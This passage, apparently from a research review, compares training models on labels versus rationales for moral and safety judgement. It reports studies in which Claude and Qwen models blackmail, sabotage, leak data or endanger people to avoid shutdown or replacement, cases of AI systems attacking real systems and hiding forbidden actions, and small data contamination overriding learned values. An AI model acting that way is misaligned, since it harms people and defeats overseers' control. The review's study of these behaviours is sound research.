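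Labels can also narrow the choice. A developer could eliminate the first two rules without writing rationales by adding the two new situations to the training set, labelled "Acceptable" and "Wrong". With rationales, however, the developer doesn't have to think of those situations in advance. This may be why guard models trained on rationales coped better with some policies that contradicted their training categories.

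### Identical answers, different lessons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested the argument with a deliberately trivial example. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations about cheese, in which the model states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordability, because they like American things, or just as a matter of taste.

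Li and colleagues wrote two model specs, which are documents that set out how a developer wants a model to behave. One spec based the cheese preferences on affordability, and the other based them on pro-American values. Before the fine-tuning, they trained each copy on a large set of synthetic documents discussing a different spec. They call this stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

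The copy with the affordability spec came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both were trained on identical answers about cheese, so the difference must come from the documents. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations generalised less well, so both contributed to the generalisation.

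This is good evidence that examples can leave it unclear which value underlies them, and that an explanation can make it clear. However, these explanations came in separate documents that discussed a general value at length, whereas the usual teacher's rationale explains one item in a few sentences and may never state the general rule.

### Teaching Claude Why

In earlier tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to prevent their own shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for training data that would stop such behaviour not only in the test but also in other situations.

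One study's main measure of misbehaviour is an average over three tests in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers had Claude generate scenarios with a similar structure, in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%, even though the training scenarios were much like the tests.

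Next, the researchers changed the assistant's responses by generating the transcripts with an added instruction to think about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, avoid deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training, so it affected the student only through the responses. Training on these transcripts reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

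| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good conduct only | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that improves the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of responses | 19% |

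The advice data is the most relevant to generalisation. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The model declines to name a threshold, explains why that decision belongs to the people who run and regulate the grid, and suggests faster ways to get approval. Nothing in the conversation resembles the situation of an AI system that is about to be replaced and has found compromising emails.

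Yet training on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens built to resemble the test. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct, the advice-trained model did better than both models trained on test-like scenarios, and the test-like data had little effect. Kutasov and colleagues saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on test-like scenarios. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

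A narrow rule could explain these failures. In the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of what it had learned about good conduct apparently applied only to the character called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when a situation falls outside what safety training covered, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes many stories about badly behaved AI.

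### What the Claude experiments leave open

The fall from 15% to 3% reflects the difference between thinner and fuller reasoning, rather than between labels and rationales, because neither set of transcripts consisted of bare labels. In a printed example from the first set, an assistant that manages ship repairs weighs its goals, decides against sabotaging a rival system and says that sabotage would compromise its integrity. In an example from the second set, the assistant reasons in more detail. It notes that changing the performance data would falsify records, calls the metric unfair and plans to object through proper channels.

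The responses may also differ in what the assistant does. An instruction to be transparent and defer to people can lead it to report a problem or ask for a decision when it would otherwise carry on with its work. A student could learn that habit from the actions alone. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap, but this control can't show whether the gap comes from better reasons or better conduct.

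The last row of the table suggests that the quality of the responses matters. In the final step, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and act, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the responses were still full answers written under an instruction to follow the constitution, and they presumably gave plenty of reasons. Yet training on them reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 19%. So adding reasons to the training data is not enough, and a developer who collects a teacher's first drafts may get little benefit. Because the final step rewrote whole responses, we can't tell whether the better reasons or the better advice made the difference.

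The result also may not apply to small models, because the student was Claude Sonnet 4, a frontier model when Anthropic released it. Sonnet 4 also wrote the advice data, so there was no larger teacher. It learned from its own answers after Anthropic had improved them with instructions and revision. It could therefore already produce the kind of reasoning it trained on, which a 1-billion-parameter student may not be able to do. It had also been through extensive safety training, so a little more data may have been enough to extend its existing habits.

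To measure the effect of the explanations, the researchers could delete them from the best responses and train a second copy of the model on what remains. For the power-grid conversation, the second copy's training data would show the model declining to name a threshold and recommending faster approval, but not its reasons. If this copy did equally well on the three tests, the gains would be due to the behaviour shown in the responses rather than the explanations. Repeating both training runs on a small open model would show whether the result holds for the student models discussed here.

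### Explanations in documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories include the AI's thoughts, which show why it acts as it does. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which feature of the stories matters, and say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work.

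Li and colleagues ran a similar test on two open models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. They first midtrained the models on documents about the spec, then trained them on short conversations that showed good conduct. The spec explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means.

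The two stages together reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3. Without the documents, training on conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. Models trained on the documents did better even when their conversations contained no written reasoning. Here, explaining the general principles reduced misbehaviour more than attaching reasons to each example. However, a conversation without written reasoning still provides more than a bare label, because the reply itself may explain a good deal.

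The advantage of the documents depends on how many conversations the developer has. Adding the documents cut the number of conversations Qwen3 needed to reach a given result by a factor of about 60 when the conversations lacked written reasoning, but only about 10 when they included it. This may be because the documents and the written reasoning supplied some of the same information. With up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misbehaviour without any documents. These comparisons rest on one training run each, and when models score near zero on a test, it can't show which is better.

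A further experiment separates reasons from sheer detail. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another added many subrules, and a third explained the values behind the rules at the same length as the subrules. Each model trained on the same amount of text. Both additions reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules. The researchers also counted how often models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harmful actions:

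| Spec | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explained values | 2% | 0% |

The explained values did best on this measure, and length can't be the reason. But subrules helped too. The underspecification argument predicts this, because any information that excludes a wrong rule should improve generalisation. For a moral classifier, the equivalent of subrules would be more labelled items near the boundary between right and wrong.

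### When a few examples contradict the explanation

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that explanations in documents can be easy to override. Their models act as dispatchers who assign crews to trading voyages. A dispatcher can choose the cheapest crew, or follow a fictional charter that shares out the work fairly and never mentions cost. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required.

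When the two rules later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As with the cheese, the models learned different rules from the same examples. Then the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. With this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

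The size of the drop is less surprising given that the other 98% of the examples fit both rules. Only the 164 could distinguish between the rules, and all of them favoured profit. A model that chose the cheapest crew would get every training example right, while one that followed the charter would get 2% wrong. Similarly, if most items with moral labels fit several rules, a small group of consistently biased labels could determine which rule the student learns, regardless of the rationales on the other items.

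The contaminated model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as well as the uncontaminated one. A developer who checked only its stated principles would have missed the change.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the documents described but the fine-tuning examples never used. The charter has seven clauses, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five, this time in cases where following the charter meant giving up more. Every model learned those five, with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53%, but Gemma 3 27B's only from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In a second setting, a made-up programming language, fine-tuning on some rules made the models less likely to use the others.

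These clauses are harder to infer than most moral rules. One bars a crew that has already completed three voyages that week, and a model could not infer that number from the other clauses. Moral reasons are more closely related to one another, so a student model that understands why using the blender is wrong has a head start in working out why loud music is wrong too. Most of the results also come from a single training run. Even so, the experiments seriously challenge the idea that a model will act on a principle once it can explain it.

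### Training on one moral theory

An and Du (2026) study something closer to ordinary moral judgement in *MoralReason*, using a small student, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. They started with 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma three times, choosing one of two actions each time: once as a utilitarian, who looks for the best outcome; once as a deontologist, who looks to duties and prohibitions; and once as a virtue ethicist, who asks what the action shows about a person's character.

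An and Du trained student models on 119 dilemmas where three moral theories disagree, with a separate run for each theory. They left out dilemmas where the theories agree, because training on those alone wouldn't teach a student which theory to follow. In one dilemma of that kind, a police officer faces an armed abuser who is threatening to kill someone and ignores orders to drop the weapon. All three theories favoured shooting, for different reasons. The theories disagreed about a soldier who finds a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Utilitarianism favoured killing him, and the other two theories opposed it.

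After some practice at writing reasons before an answer, the student learned by reinforcement learning. It wrote four answers to each dilemma, and each answer received the reward

$$R = R_{\text{action}} + \min(0.3\,k,\ 2),$$

where $R_{\text{action}}$ is 3 if the chosen action fits the theory, $-1$ if it doesn't and $-3$ if the choice is unclear. The number $k$ counts how many of the theory's keywords appear in the reasoning. The right action always earns more than the wrong one, because a wrong action with the maximum keyword bonus gets only 1. But a sound argument earns no more than a poor one with the same keywords. The method trains the student to use a theory's vocabulary, which is a weak substitute for its reasoning.

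An and Du tested the student on 50 other dilemmas, with no mention of any theory in the prompt. Their alignment score for a theory $f$ is

$$\tilde{s}_f = \frac{\exp(s_f/\tau)}{\sum_g \exp(s_g/\tau)},$$

where $s_f$ is roughly the share of dilemmas in which the student chose that theory's action, the sum covers all three theories, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the formula exaggerates differences. The utilitarian score rose from .207 to .964 and the deontological score from .207 to .657. The score for virtue ethics started at .586 and never improved.

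A student could score .964 while giving the utilitarian answer less than 96% of the time. If $\tau$ were 0.1, for example, a student that chose the utilitarian action in 70% of dilemmas, the virtue action in 32% and the deontological action in 28% would get that score. An and Du also report each student's best score, measured on the same 50 dilemmas. The deontological student peaked halfway through training and then declined, so a developer without those test items might have stopped at a worse point.

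The test items are new, but they come from the same dataset as the training items and have the same format. An and Du call them out-of-distribution, though a stricter test would use dilemmas from another source. An and Du also did not train a student with the action reward alone. The 119 dilemmas already distinguish between the theories, so labels might have been enough to teach the student which theory to follow. An easy way to test this would be to set the keyword bonus to zero and repeat the runs.

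### When label training transfers badly

If labels are consistent with more than one rule, training on a few of them should sometimes make a model worse on unfamiliar material. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found this with moral foundations in *MoVa*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on between 50 and 30,000 labelled examples to mark which foundations were relevant to tweets, news articles and Reddit comments. They then tested it on four other collections: rules of thumb from Social Chemistry and MIC, longer arguments, and short scenarios written by psychologists.

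After training on 50 or 300 examples, the model often performed worse than the same model with only a prompt, especially on loyalty and sanctity. With 3,000 examples, it improved on care, authority and fairness but still did worse on loyalty and sanctity. With 30,000, it improved in most cases, but the prompted model was still the best method tested in 12 of the 20 combinations of collection and foundation. DeBERTa's lead over prompted models had similarly shrunk when its training and test posts came from different sites.

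The prompted model could also handle liberty, a category missing from the fine-tuning data, which labelled only five other foundations. When its prompt included liberty, GPT-4o-mini made one mistake on the psychologists' scenarios and did about as well on MIC as classifiers trained on that dataset. A developer whose categories may change should test a prompted model before training anything, provided the model is capable enough. GPT-4o-mini may well be stronger than the students in most of the moral experiments.

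*MoVa* shows that label training can transfer badly, but not that training on rationales would transfer better, because Chen and colleagues didn't train a model on rationales. In their closest test, they asked the prompted model to give reasons before its labels, which didn't significantly improve its results on the tweets, news and Reddit comments. This is weak evidence about training, since a student model can benefit from training on rationales even if it doesn't write them at test time. The task also differs from moral judgement, because the model marks which values a text touches on, not whether somebody acted wrongly.

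In December 2026, seven months after Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, its interpretability team gave a more pessimistic assessment. Writing for the team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also refers to recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

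This is a general judgement by people who study the models closely, and it doesn't compare training with and without reasons. It is still relevant to rationales because Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic had used their methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The models Lindsey had in mind had therefore probably learned from explanations of good conduct as well as examples of it. The explanations may have helped the models generalise further than examples alone would have, but they did not make good conduct reliable in unfamiliar situations.

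## When rationale training does harm

A student trained on rationales can end up worse than one trained on labels, and sometimes worse than it was before training. It may lose accuracy, write harmful text that its teacher avoided, or give reasons that had little to do with its verdict. A developer who checks only accuracy will miss the harmful text and the misleading reasons.

### Explanations that teach the wrong features

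A rationale can lower accuracy if it directs the student to features that sound relevant but don't predict the label. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TLRD*, trained students to make predictions from rows of data, such as whether a borrower will default on a loan. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote either free-form explanations or explanations in a fixed format. For the fixed format, it also saw statistics for the whole dataset and similar past cases, and had to use them as evidence. The table gives F1, averaged over the classes and multiplied by 100, on a set of OkCupid dating profiles:

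| Student | Before training | Free-form rationales | Rationales with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 46.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.6 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.3 | 44.8 | 56.1 |

Two of the three students performed worse after training on free-form rationales than before. All three improved with the evidence-based rationales, even though they were given only the row at test time. In the loan data, for example, 78% of borrowers who defaulted had submitted a certain document, compared with 70% of the others. A single row doesn't show this difference, so a teacher given one row at a time relies on general assumptions. A teacher that explains moral labels may likewise lack information about the conventions of a particular group of annotators.

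The damage was limited to the dating profiles; on the loan data, free-form rationales improved all three students. CatBoost, a conventional program that combines many decision trees and learns from labels alone, scored 58.9 on the profiles, higher than any student in the table.

### Leaving the reasons out of the loss

A student model that already has a reasoning mode may lose something by copying its teacher's reasoning. Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, trained two Qwen3.5 models to answer questions by calling software tools, for instance to find a company's accounts and calculate its growth. They first ran sequences of tool calls and kept those that worked. A language model then wrote a question, reasoning and an answer for each sequence, so the reasoning explains steps that the program had already taken.

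The researchers trained each student on 1,000 examples in two ways. In one version, the loss covered the whole text. In the other, the reasoning stayed in the text but the loss skipped it. The table gives results in per cent on 200 new tasks, with reasoning switched on:

| Version | 4B: gave an answer | 4B: correct numbers | 9B: gave an answer | 9B: correct numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.0 | 5.5 | 53.5 | 5.9 |
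| Loss includes reasoning | 35.0 | 5.9 | 17.5 | 6.4 |
| Loss skips reasoning | 59.5 | 9.8 | 86.0 | 8.3 |

Both students finished fewer tasks after training with the reasoning in the loss than they had before training. The larger student gave an answer only 17.5% of the time, compared with 86.0% when the loss excluded the reasoning.

The difference in correctness is much smaller. For the larger student it is about two percentage points, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.6. If unanswered tasks count as zero, the student trained on the reasoning got about 36% of the numbers right in the answers it gave, compared with 10% for the other student. It may have answered only the easier questions, but its main problem seems to have been failing to finish. It averaged 6.7 tool calls per task, against 4.0 for the other student, and the test allowed eight turns, so it probably often ran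 out of turns.

Ouajdi and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from reasoning written after the fact. A writer who already knows which tool call comes last doesn't need to work out when to stop, so the student may not have learned to do so either. Label-conditioned rationales carry a similar risk because their writer also starts from the outcome.

Excluding the reasoning from the loss is a simple remedy, but it suits only student models that can already reason in writing. An older model such as T5 would have no reasoning to write before its answer. The experiment also has no version trained on text without the reasoning, so it can't show whether the rationales helped even as context.

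### Switching on reasoning after label training

Problems also arise when a developer trains a student on labels and then asks it to reason. In *GRADE*, Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 14B to judge whether a maths tutor's reply identifies a pupil's mistake. The possible labels were "Yes", "No" and "To some extent". The student's F1 fell from .72 with its thinking mode off to .22 with it on. Scores on three related judgements also fell, to between .24 and .29.

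A program that always answered "Yes" would score about .29, because roughly 78% of the labels are "Yes". The student had therefore stopped doing the task properly, much like the label-trained students that scored below chance on MIC. Bhalerao and colleagues found that the student left its reasoning section empty and then solved the maths problem instead of judging the tutor. Before fine-tuning, switching on thinking had lowered F1 only from .62 to .52.

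The harm came from training the student on labels and having it use a mode that the training had not prepared it for. The paper describes no teacher rationales in the training data, so this result is not evidence against them.

Adding 1,000 synthetic tutor replies with the two rarer labels restored F1 to .72 and made every output readable again. The reason is unclear, because the new examples included labels but no reasoning. They also made the labels more balanced and lengthened training by almost half. The same method raised a 27-billion-parameter Gemma student, tested without reasoning, from .30 to .75. More balanced data may therefore fix failed training runs in general.

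Even after this repair, the Qwen student did no better with reasoning than without it. Bhalerao and colleagues recommend using the reasoning mode to create training data and switching it off for classification, which also uses less energy.

### A student that stops using some labels

Better average scores can hide the loss of a whole category. Feng (2026), in *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit*, trained a student with 64 million parameters on evidence from restaurant reviews. The student must decide whether the evidence supports a claim about a restaurant, refutes it or is insufficient. It must also decide whether to answer a request for a recommendation or abstain.

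Three teacher models each wrote a response to 4,330 items. Feng then fitted a filter that estimates how likely a response is to contain the correct decision. One student trained on the responses that passed, and another also gave more weight to those with higher estimates. The table gives averages over three training runs, with F1 averaged over the five labels:

| Training material | Accuracy | F1 |
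|---|---|---|
| Original labels | .588 | .586 |
| Teacher answers without reasons | .353 | .308 |
| One teacher's rationales | .380 | .340 |
| Three teachers' rationales, unfiltered | .468 | .345 |
| Three teachers' rationales, filtered | .660 | .530 |
| Three teachers' rationales, filtered and weighted | .634 | .477 |

The weighted student was more accurate than the one trained on the original labels, but it did not recognise a refuted claim in any run. In two of the three runs, it answered "not enough information" to all 167 claims. A model that declined to commit on every test item, including the recommendations, would score .584, so the student's accuracy of .634 is a poor measure of its ability to judge evidence.

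The student trained on unfiltered rationales also missed every refuted claim, so the filter didn't cause all of this failure. But that student recognised 79% of the supported claims, while the weighted student recognised 3%. In the two runs with no definite verdicts, the highest probabilities for any definite verdict were .542 and .545, just below the .55 that the program required, so the student may have learned more about the claims than its outputs show. A developer can catch this failure by checking each label separately, and should set such thresholds on items kept out of the final test.

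The label-trained student's high F1 is weaker evidence against rationales than it seems. The other students learned from the teachers' decisions, and the teachers often gave definite answers when the evidence was insufficient. Among the students trained on unfiltered teacher responses, those that learned from rationales did slightly better than the one that learned from answers alone. The teachers' wrong answers therefore probably did more harm than their rationales. The original labels also had flaws, since people had checked only 353 of the 4,330.

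### The practical case for answers alone

Training on answers alone avoids several of these problems. A developer can check a table of labels for errors and imbalance much faster than thousands of paragraphs. The student can't pick up a leaked phrase or a teacher's bad argument, and it writes only one word at test time. In the best-controlled comparisons on standard safety tests, rationales improved F1 by no more than about .02. For a classifier with stable rules and good human labels, answer-only training is a sensible starting point. Feng's results suggest more caution when the answers come from a teacher.

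In *Position*, Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026) call training without rationales the industry standard for small models, but argue that it encourages shortcuts. They prove that an answer-only student must make some errors if the right answer depends on information outside its input. The proof also applies to a student trained on rationales, because it sees the same input. For example, whether it is wrong to run a blender at 5am may depend on what the flatmates have agreed, and a student can't learn what was agreed in a new flat by training on reasons. Singh and colleagues recommend looking up such facts in an external source, which a developer can do with either kind of student.

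Their formula for comparing the costs of two systems is more useful here. Suppose that rationales add $B$ to the cost of building a classifier and $C$ to the cost of each message, and that they lower the error rate by $R$. If one error costs $\lambda$ and the service handles $N$ messages, the rationales pay for themselves when

$$\lambda R > C + \frac{B}{N}.$$

If writing reasons costs an extra $0.0001 per message and prevents one error in every 100 messages, it is worthwhile only when an error costs more than one cent, ignoring the cost of building. If the reasons prevent no errors, as in Na's experiment with a guard model, accuracy alone can't justify their cost. The formula also gives the best argument against training on answers alone. A student that learns from rationales but outputs only the label has a $C$ of roughly zero, and $B/N$ becomes tiny in a busy service, so even a very small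 gain in accuracy would be worthwhile.

### Harmful reasons for correct verdicts

Training on rationales can greatly raise a student model's accuracy but still make its text worse. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to recognise when a question calls for attention to real differences between groups of people. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic to direct its religious education, but an employer should not consider ethnicity when choosing a software engineer. Before this training, the model distinguished between groups almost every time, and got only 11.3% of the items that called for equal treatment right.

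DeepSeek was given the labels for 4,800 training items and wrote a rationale for each. Training the student on these rationales raised its accuracy from 39.0% to 68.2%, while training on labels alone raised it to about 52%. This is one of the larger gains from rationales over training on labels alone. But the student's explanations also became more harmful, which Pan and colleagues call harm drift. In their illustration, the student correctly accepts a diocese's preference but adds that Catholics have a superior moral understanding.

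The teacher's rationales showed harmful patterns on 2.0% of prompts. The student's rationales were more harmful than the untrained model's on 435 of the 1,624 test prompts (26.8%). In 160 of these cases, the untrained model's text had been safe. In the other 275, it was already harmful and the student's was worse.

The training data contained so few harmful rationales that the student can't have copied most of its harmful output from them. More likely, training taught it to discuss sensitive differences without the teacher's care. Before training, 26.8% of its outputs were refusals, evasions or otherwise unreadable, but afterwards it always gave a verdict with reasons, and an explanation offers more opportunities for harm than a refusal. Fine-tuning on any data may also weaken a model's safe behavior, since Pan and colleagues report that toxicity rose after label training too.

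The rate is uncertain. Nearly two thirds of the cases were in a category that includes failing to point out a harm that the untrained model had identified, and the untrained model reported relevant group differences almost everywhere. DeepSeek, which was also the teacher, made the final judgment of harm. In a check against human annotators, 72% of the cases that the detection method flagged were real. At that rate, about 310 of the 435 cases would be real.

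The figures also don't fit the method as described. A rationale should count as a case only if its toxicity score is more than .01 higher than that of the untrained model's rationale. After repair, 119 cases remained (7.3% of the prompts), so at least 7.3% of the repaired student's scores should exceed .01. Yet 95% of its scores are reportedly below about .0001. Unless the researchers applied a different rule to the remaining cases, one of these figures must be wrong.

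### Repairing the student

To repair the student, Pan and colleagues had the teacher write a safer rationale for each harmful case, using the correct label, abstract language and two to four sentences. They kept a new rationale only if it had a lower toxicity score than the student's and supported the right verdict. They then continued training on the original data together with the new rationales, giving more weight to severe cases. They also tried to prevent the harm from the start. The table compares the results:

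| Method | Harmful cases | Accuracy on equal-treatment items |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rationales | 435 | 71.6% |
| Ordinary rationales, then repair | 119 | 72.6% |
| Stricter safety instructions for the teacher | 182 | 59.6% |
| Rationales of one or two sentences | 95 | 52.3% |

Repair seems to remove most of the harm without lowering accuracy, while prevention lowers it by 12 to 19 points. But the comparison is biased towards repair, because Pan and colleagues searched the test set for harmful cases, trained on safer rationales for those same prompts, and then retested the student on them. The new training data also contained the correct labels. The accuracy figures from before the repair don't have this problem, but the fall to 119 cases may not carry over to new prompts. A developer should search for harmful cases in one set of items and measure the effect of the repair on another.

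Results on other material are mixed. On 280 open-ended questions, the repaired student dealt properly with harmful premises 90.0% of the time, up from 69.3% for the untrained model, and refused far less often. On four publicly available safety collections, toxicity fell on two, but hate speech scores rose on two. Pan and colleagues attribute most of that rise to a classifier that reacts to any mention of certain groups, even in replies that argue against hatred. The main results on these collections compare the repaired student only with the untrained model, so they don't show what the repair contributed.

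If users need only the verdict, a label-first or multi-task student can give it without showing them a harmful explanation. Pan and colleagues' students write their reasons first, so the study doesn't show whether the other two kinds of student would keep the gain in accuracy.

### Faithfulness

A rationale can be harmless and convincing but still misstate why the model reached its verdict. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated rationale reflects what determined the model's answer. Suppose a student model has learned that acts at 5am are usually wrong. It may label running a blender at 5am as wrong because of the hour alone, but write that the noise wakes the flatmates. A reviewer would approve of that reason and discover the fault only when the student labelled a quiet run at 5am as wrong.

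*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that large models, even those built to reason, such as DeepSeek R1, often leave out what actually influenced their answers. Label-conditioned rationales can add to the problem, because a student may learn to produce a verdict and a defence of it without learning to connect them.

Wang and colleagues tried to train for faithfulness in 2023 with a method called SCOTT, which changes both the teacher's rationales and the student's training. When the teacher writes a rationale, the method favours words that fit the correct label better than a wrong one. In outline, the score of a possible next word $t$ is

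$$\log p(t \mid x, y, r_{<t}) + \log \frac{p(t \mid x, y, r_{<t})}{p(t \mid x, y', r_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the item, $y$ is the correct label, $y'$ is a wrong one and $r_{<t}$ is the rationale so far. For the blender, "sleep" should score well because it is more likely in an explanation of "Wrong" than in one of "Acceptable". A phrase that suits either label gains nothing from the second term.

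The student then trains on ordinary rationales and on counterfactual ones, which support the wrong label. If the rationale describes an empty flat with thick walls, the student has to answer "Acceptable", whatever the original item said. A marker in the input identifies which kind of rationale each example contains. Training on both kinds pushes the student to base its verdict on the rationale instead of on the item alone.

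On commonsense and factual questions, SCOTT students were about as accurate as students trained on ordinary rationales, and the SCOTT students' rationales were more faithful, as measured by leakage-adjusted simulatability. Correcting the SCOTT students' rationales also improved their answers more than correcting the other students' rationales did.

SCOTT makes the student's verdict follow from its rationale but doesn't ensure that the rationale is sound, so the student will also follow a bad one. For moral items, the method also requires someone to generate arguments for wrong verdicts. A developer would be training the student on defences of cruelty or theft, which seems unwise given how easily harmful reasoning appeared in Pan and colleagues' student.

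### Grounds that differ from people's

A model can reach the same verdict as people but give different reasons. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, three leading commercial models matched the majority human label on 88 to 89% of moral items but often cited different principles. People also disagree with each other about reasons, though somewhat less than they disagree with models. When classifying the reason behind a verdict about fairness or desert, two people chose the same category 73% of the time, while a person and a model did so 65% of the time. For excuses, the figures were 63% and 54%.

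A model's stated reasons can differ from people's and still be faithful to how it reached its answer. For example, it may really base its verdict on harm where most people would think of a broken promise. Machidon and colleagues treat the stated principles only as what a model expresses, not as evidence of what caused its answer. In distillation, a student could therefore reproduce its teacher's reasons perfectly and still misrepresent why the annotators chose their labels.

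Kasat and colleagues looked for conflicts between a model's reasons and its choices. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. Other models sorted the responses into the six stages of Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which runs from fear of punishment to universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of responses, compared with about 20% for human adults.

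The models' reasons and choices broadly matched, with an association of .61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of a lower stage. They call this moral decoupling and regard it as a logical inconsistency.

That interpretation is open to doubt, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not actions. Someone can oppose stealing the drug because they fear prison or because they respect a law that protects everyone. A choice that seems to belong to a lower stage may therefore fit a principled argument. A more direct test would be to check whether the stated reasons support the chosen action or its opposite.

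The uniformity of the responses may matter more for distillation. The average stage differed by only a third of a point between the highest- and lowest-scoring dilemmas. If a teacher writes in the same elevated style about every case, its student may learn the style and little about the individual cases.

Both studies tested large models as released, not students trained on their rationales. Whether distillation makes these mismatches better or worse is still unknown.

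### Using a student's reasons for oversight

A persuasive rationale is poor evidence that a moral verdict is right. *MOREBENCH* (2025) grades moral reasoning separately from the conclusion, using over 23,000 criteria that experts in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 scenarios. The criteria include whether the reasoning identifies the people affected and weighs the competing considerations. In 30 cases, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sides scored almost the same, at .53 and .55. This is desirable in a test of reasoning about real dilemmas, but it means a reviewer can't approve a verdict just because the argument for it is good.

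Rationales are more useful for finding mistakes. If a student writes that the speaker in the car item caused the crash, a reviewer can see that it misread the situation. A rationale-first student's reasons are more useful to a reviewer than a label-first student's, because they come before the verdict and can affect it, as they did in the experiment where Liu and colleagues replaced the moral foundations that their student had named.

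Reviewers can also test faithfulness directly. They can change the fact the rationale cites, for instance by sending the flatmates away for the weekend, and check whether the verdict changes. They can also change something the rationale never mentions, such as the person's name, and check that the verdict stays the same. These tests need only a few extra queries per item and don't require reviewers to trust the student's explanation.

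### Explanation collapse

The opposing argument is that label training leaves a reviewer with no explanation to inspect. Liang and colleagues describe "explanation collapse", in which a language model fine-tuned only on labels gives terse answers and no longer explains itself reliably. This would be a serious loss for a moderation service whose users may want to appeal decisions, or for a lender that has to tell applicants why it refused them a loan.

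Label training could plausibly collapse a student's ability to explain its answers, because the loss rewards it for producing one word and stopping, and nothing in the training data helps preserve that ability. The label-trained students on MIC also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. But Liang and colleagues take the idea of this collapse from earlier work and don't measure it in their main experiments. A developer could measure it by asking the same model for reasons before and after label training and having people rate how well each explanation fits the item.

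A second model can explain the verdicts of a student trained on labels, but its explanations are only guesses at how the student reached them. A student trained on rationales at least produces its own explanations, which a reviewer can test against its behaviour.

A dual-mode student is a compromise, but the reasons it gives when a user appeals may not explain the original quick verdict. The developer can run both modes on a sample of messages and have a person examine the cases where the verdicts differ. The developer can then use the share of such cases to decide how far to rely on the explanations.
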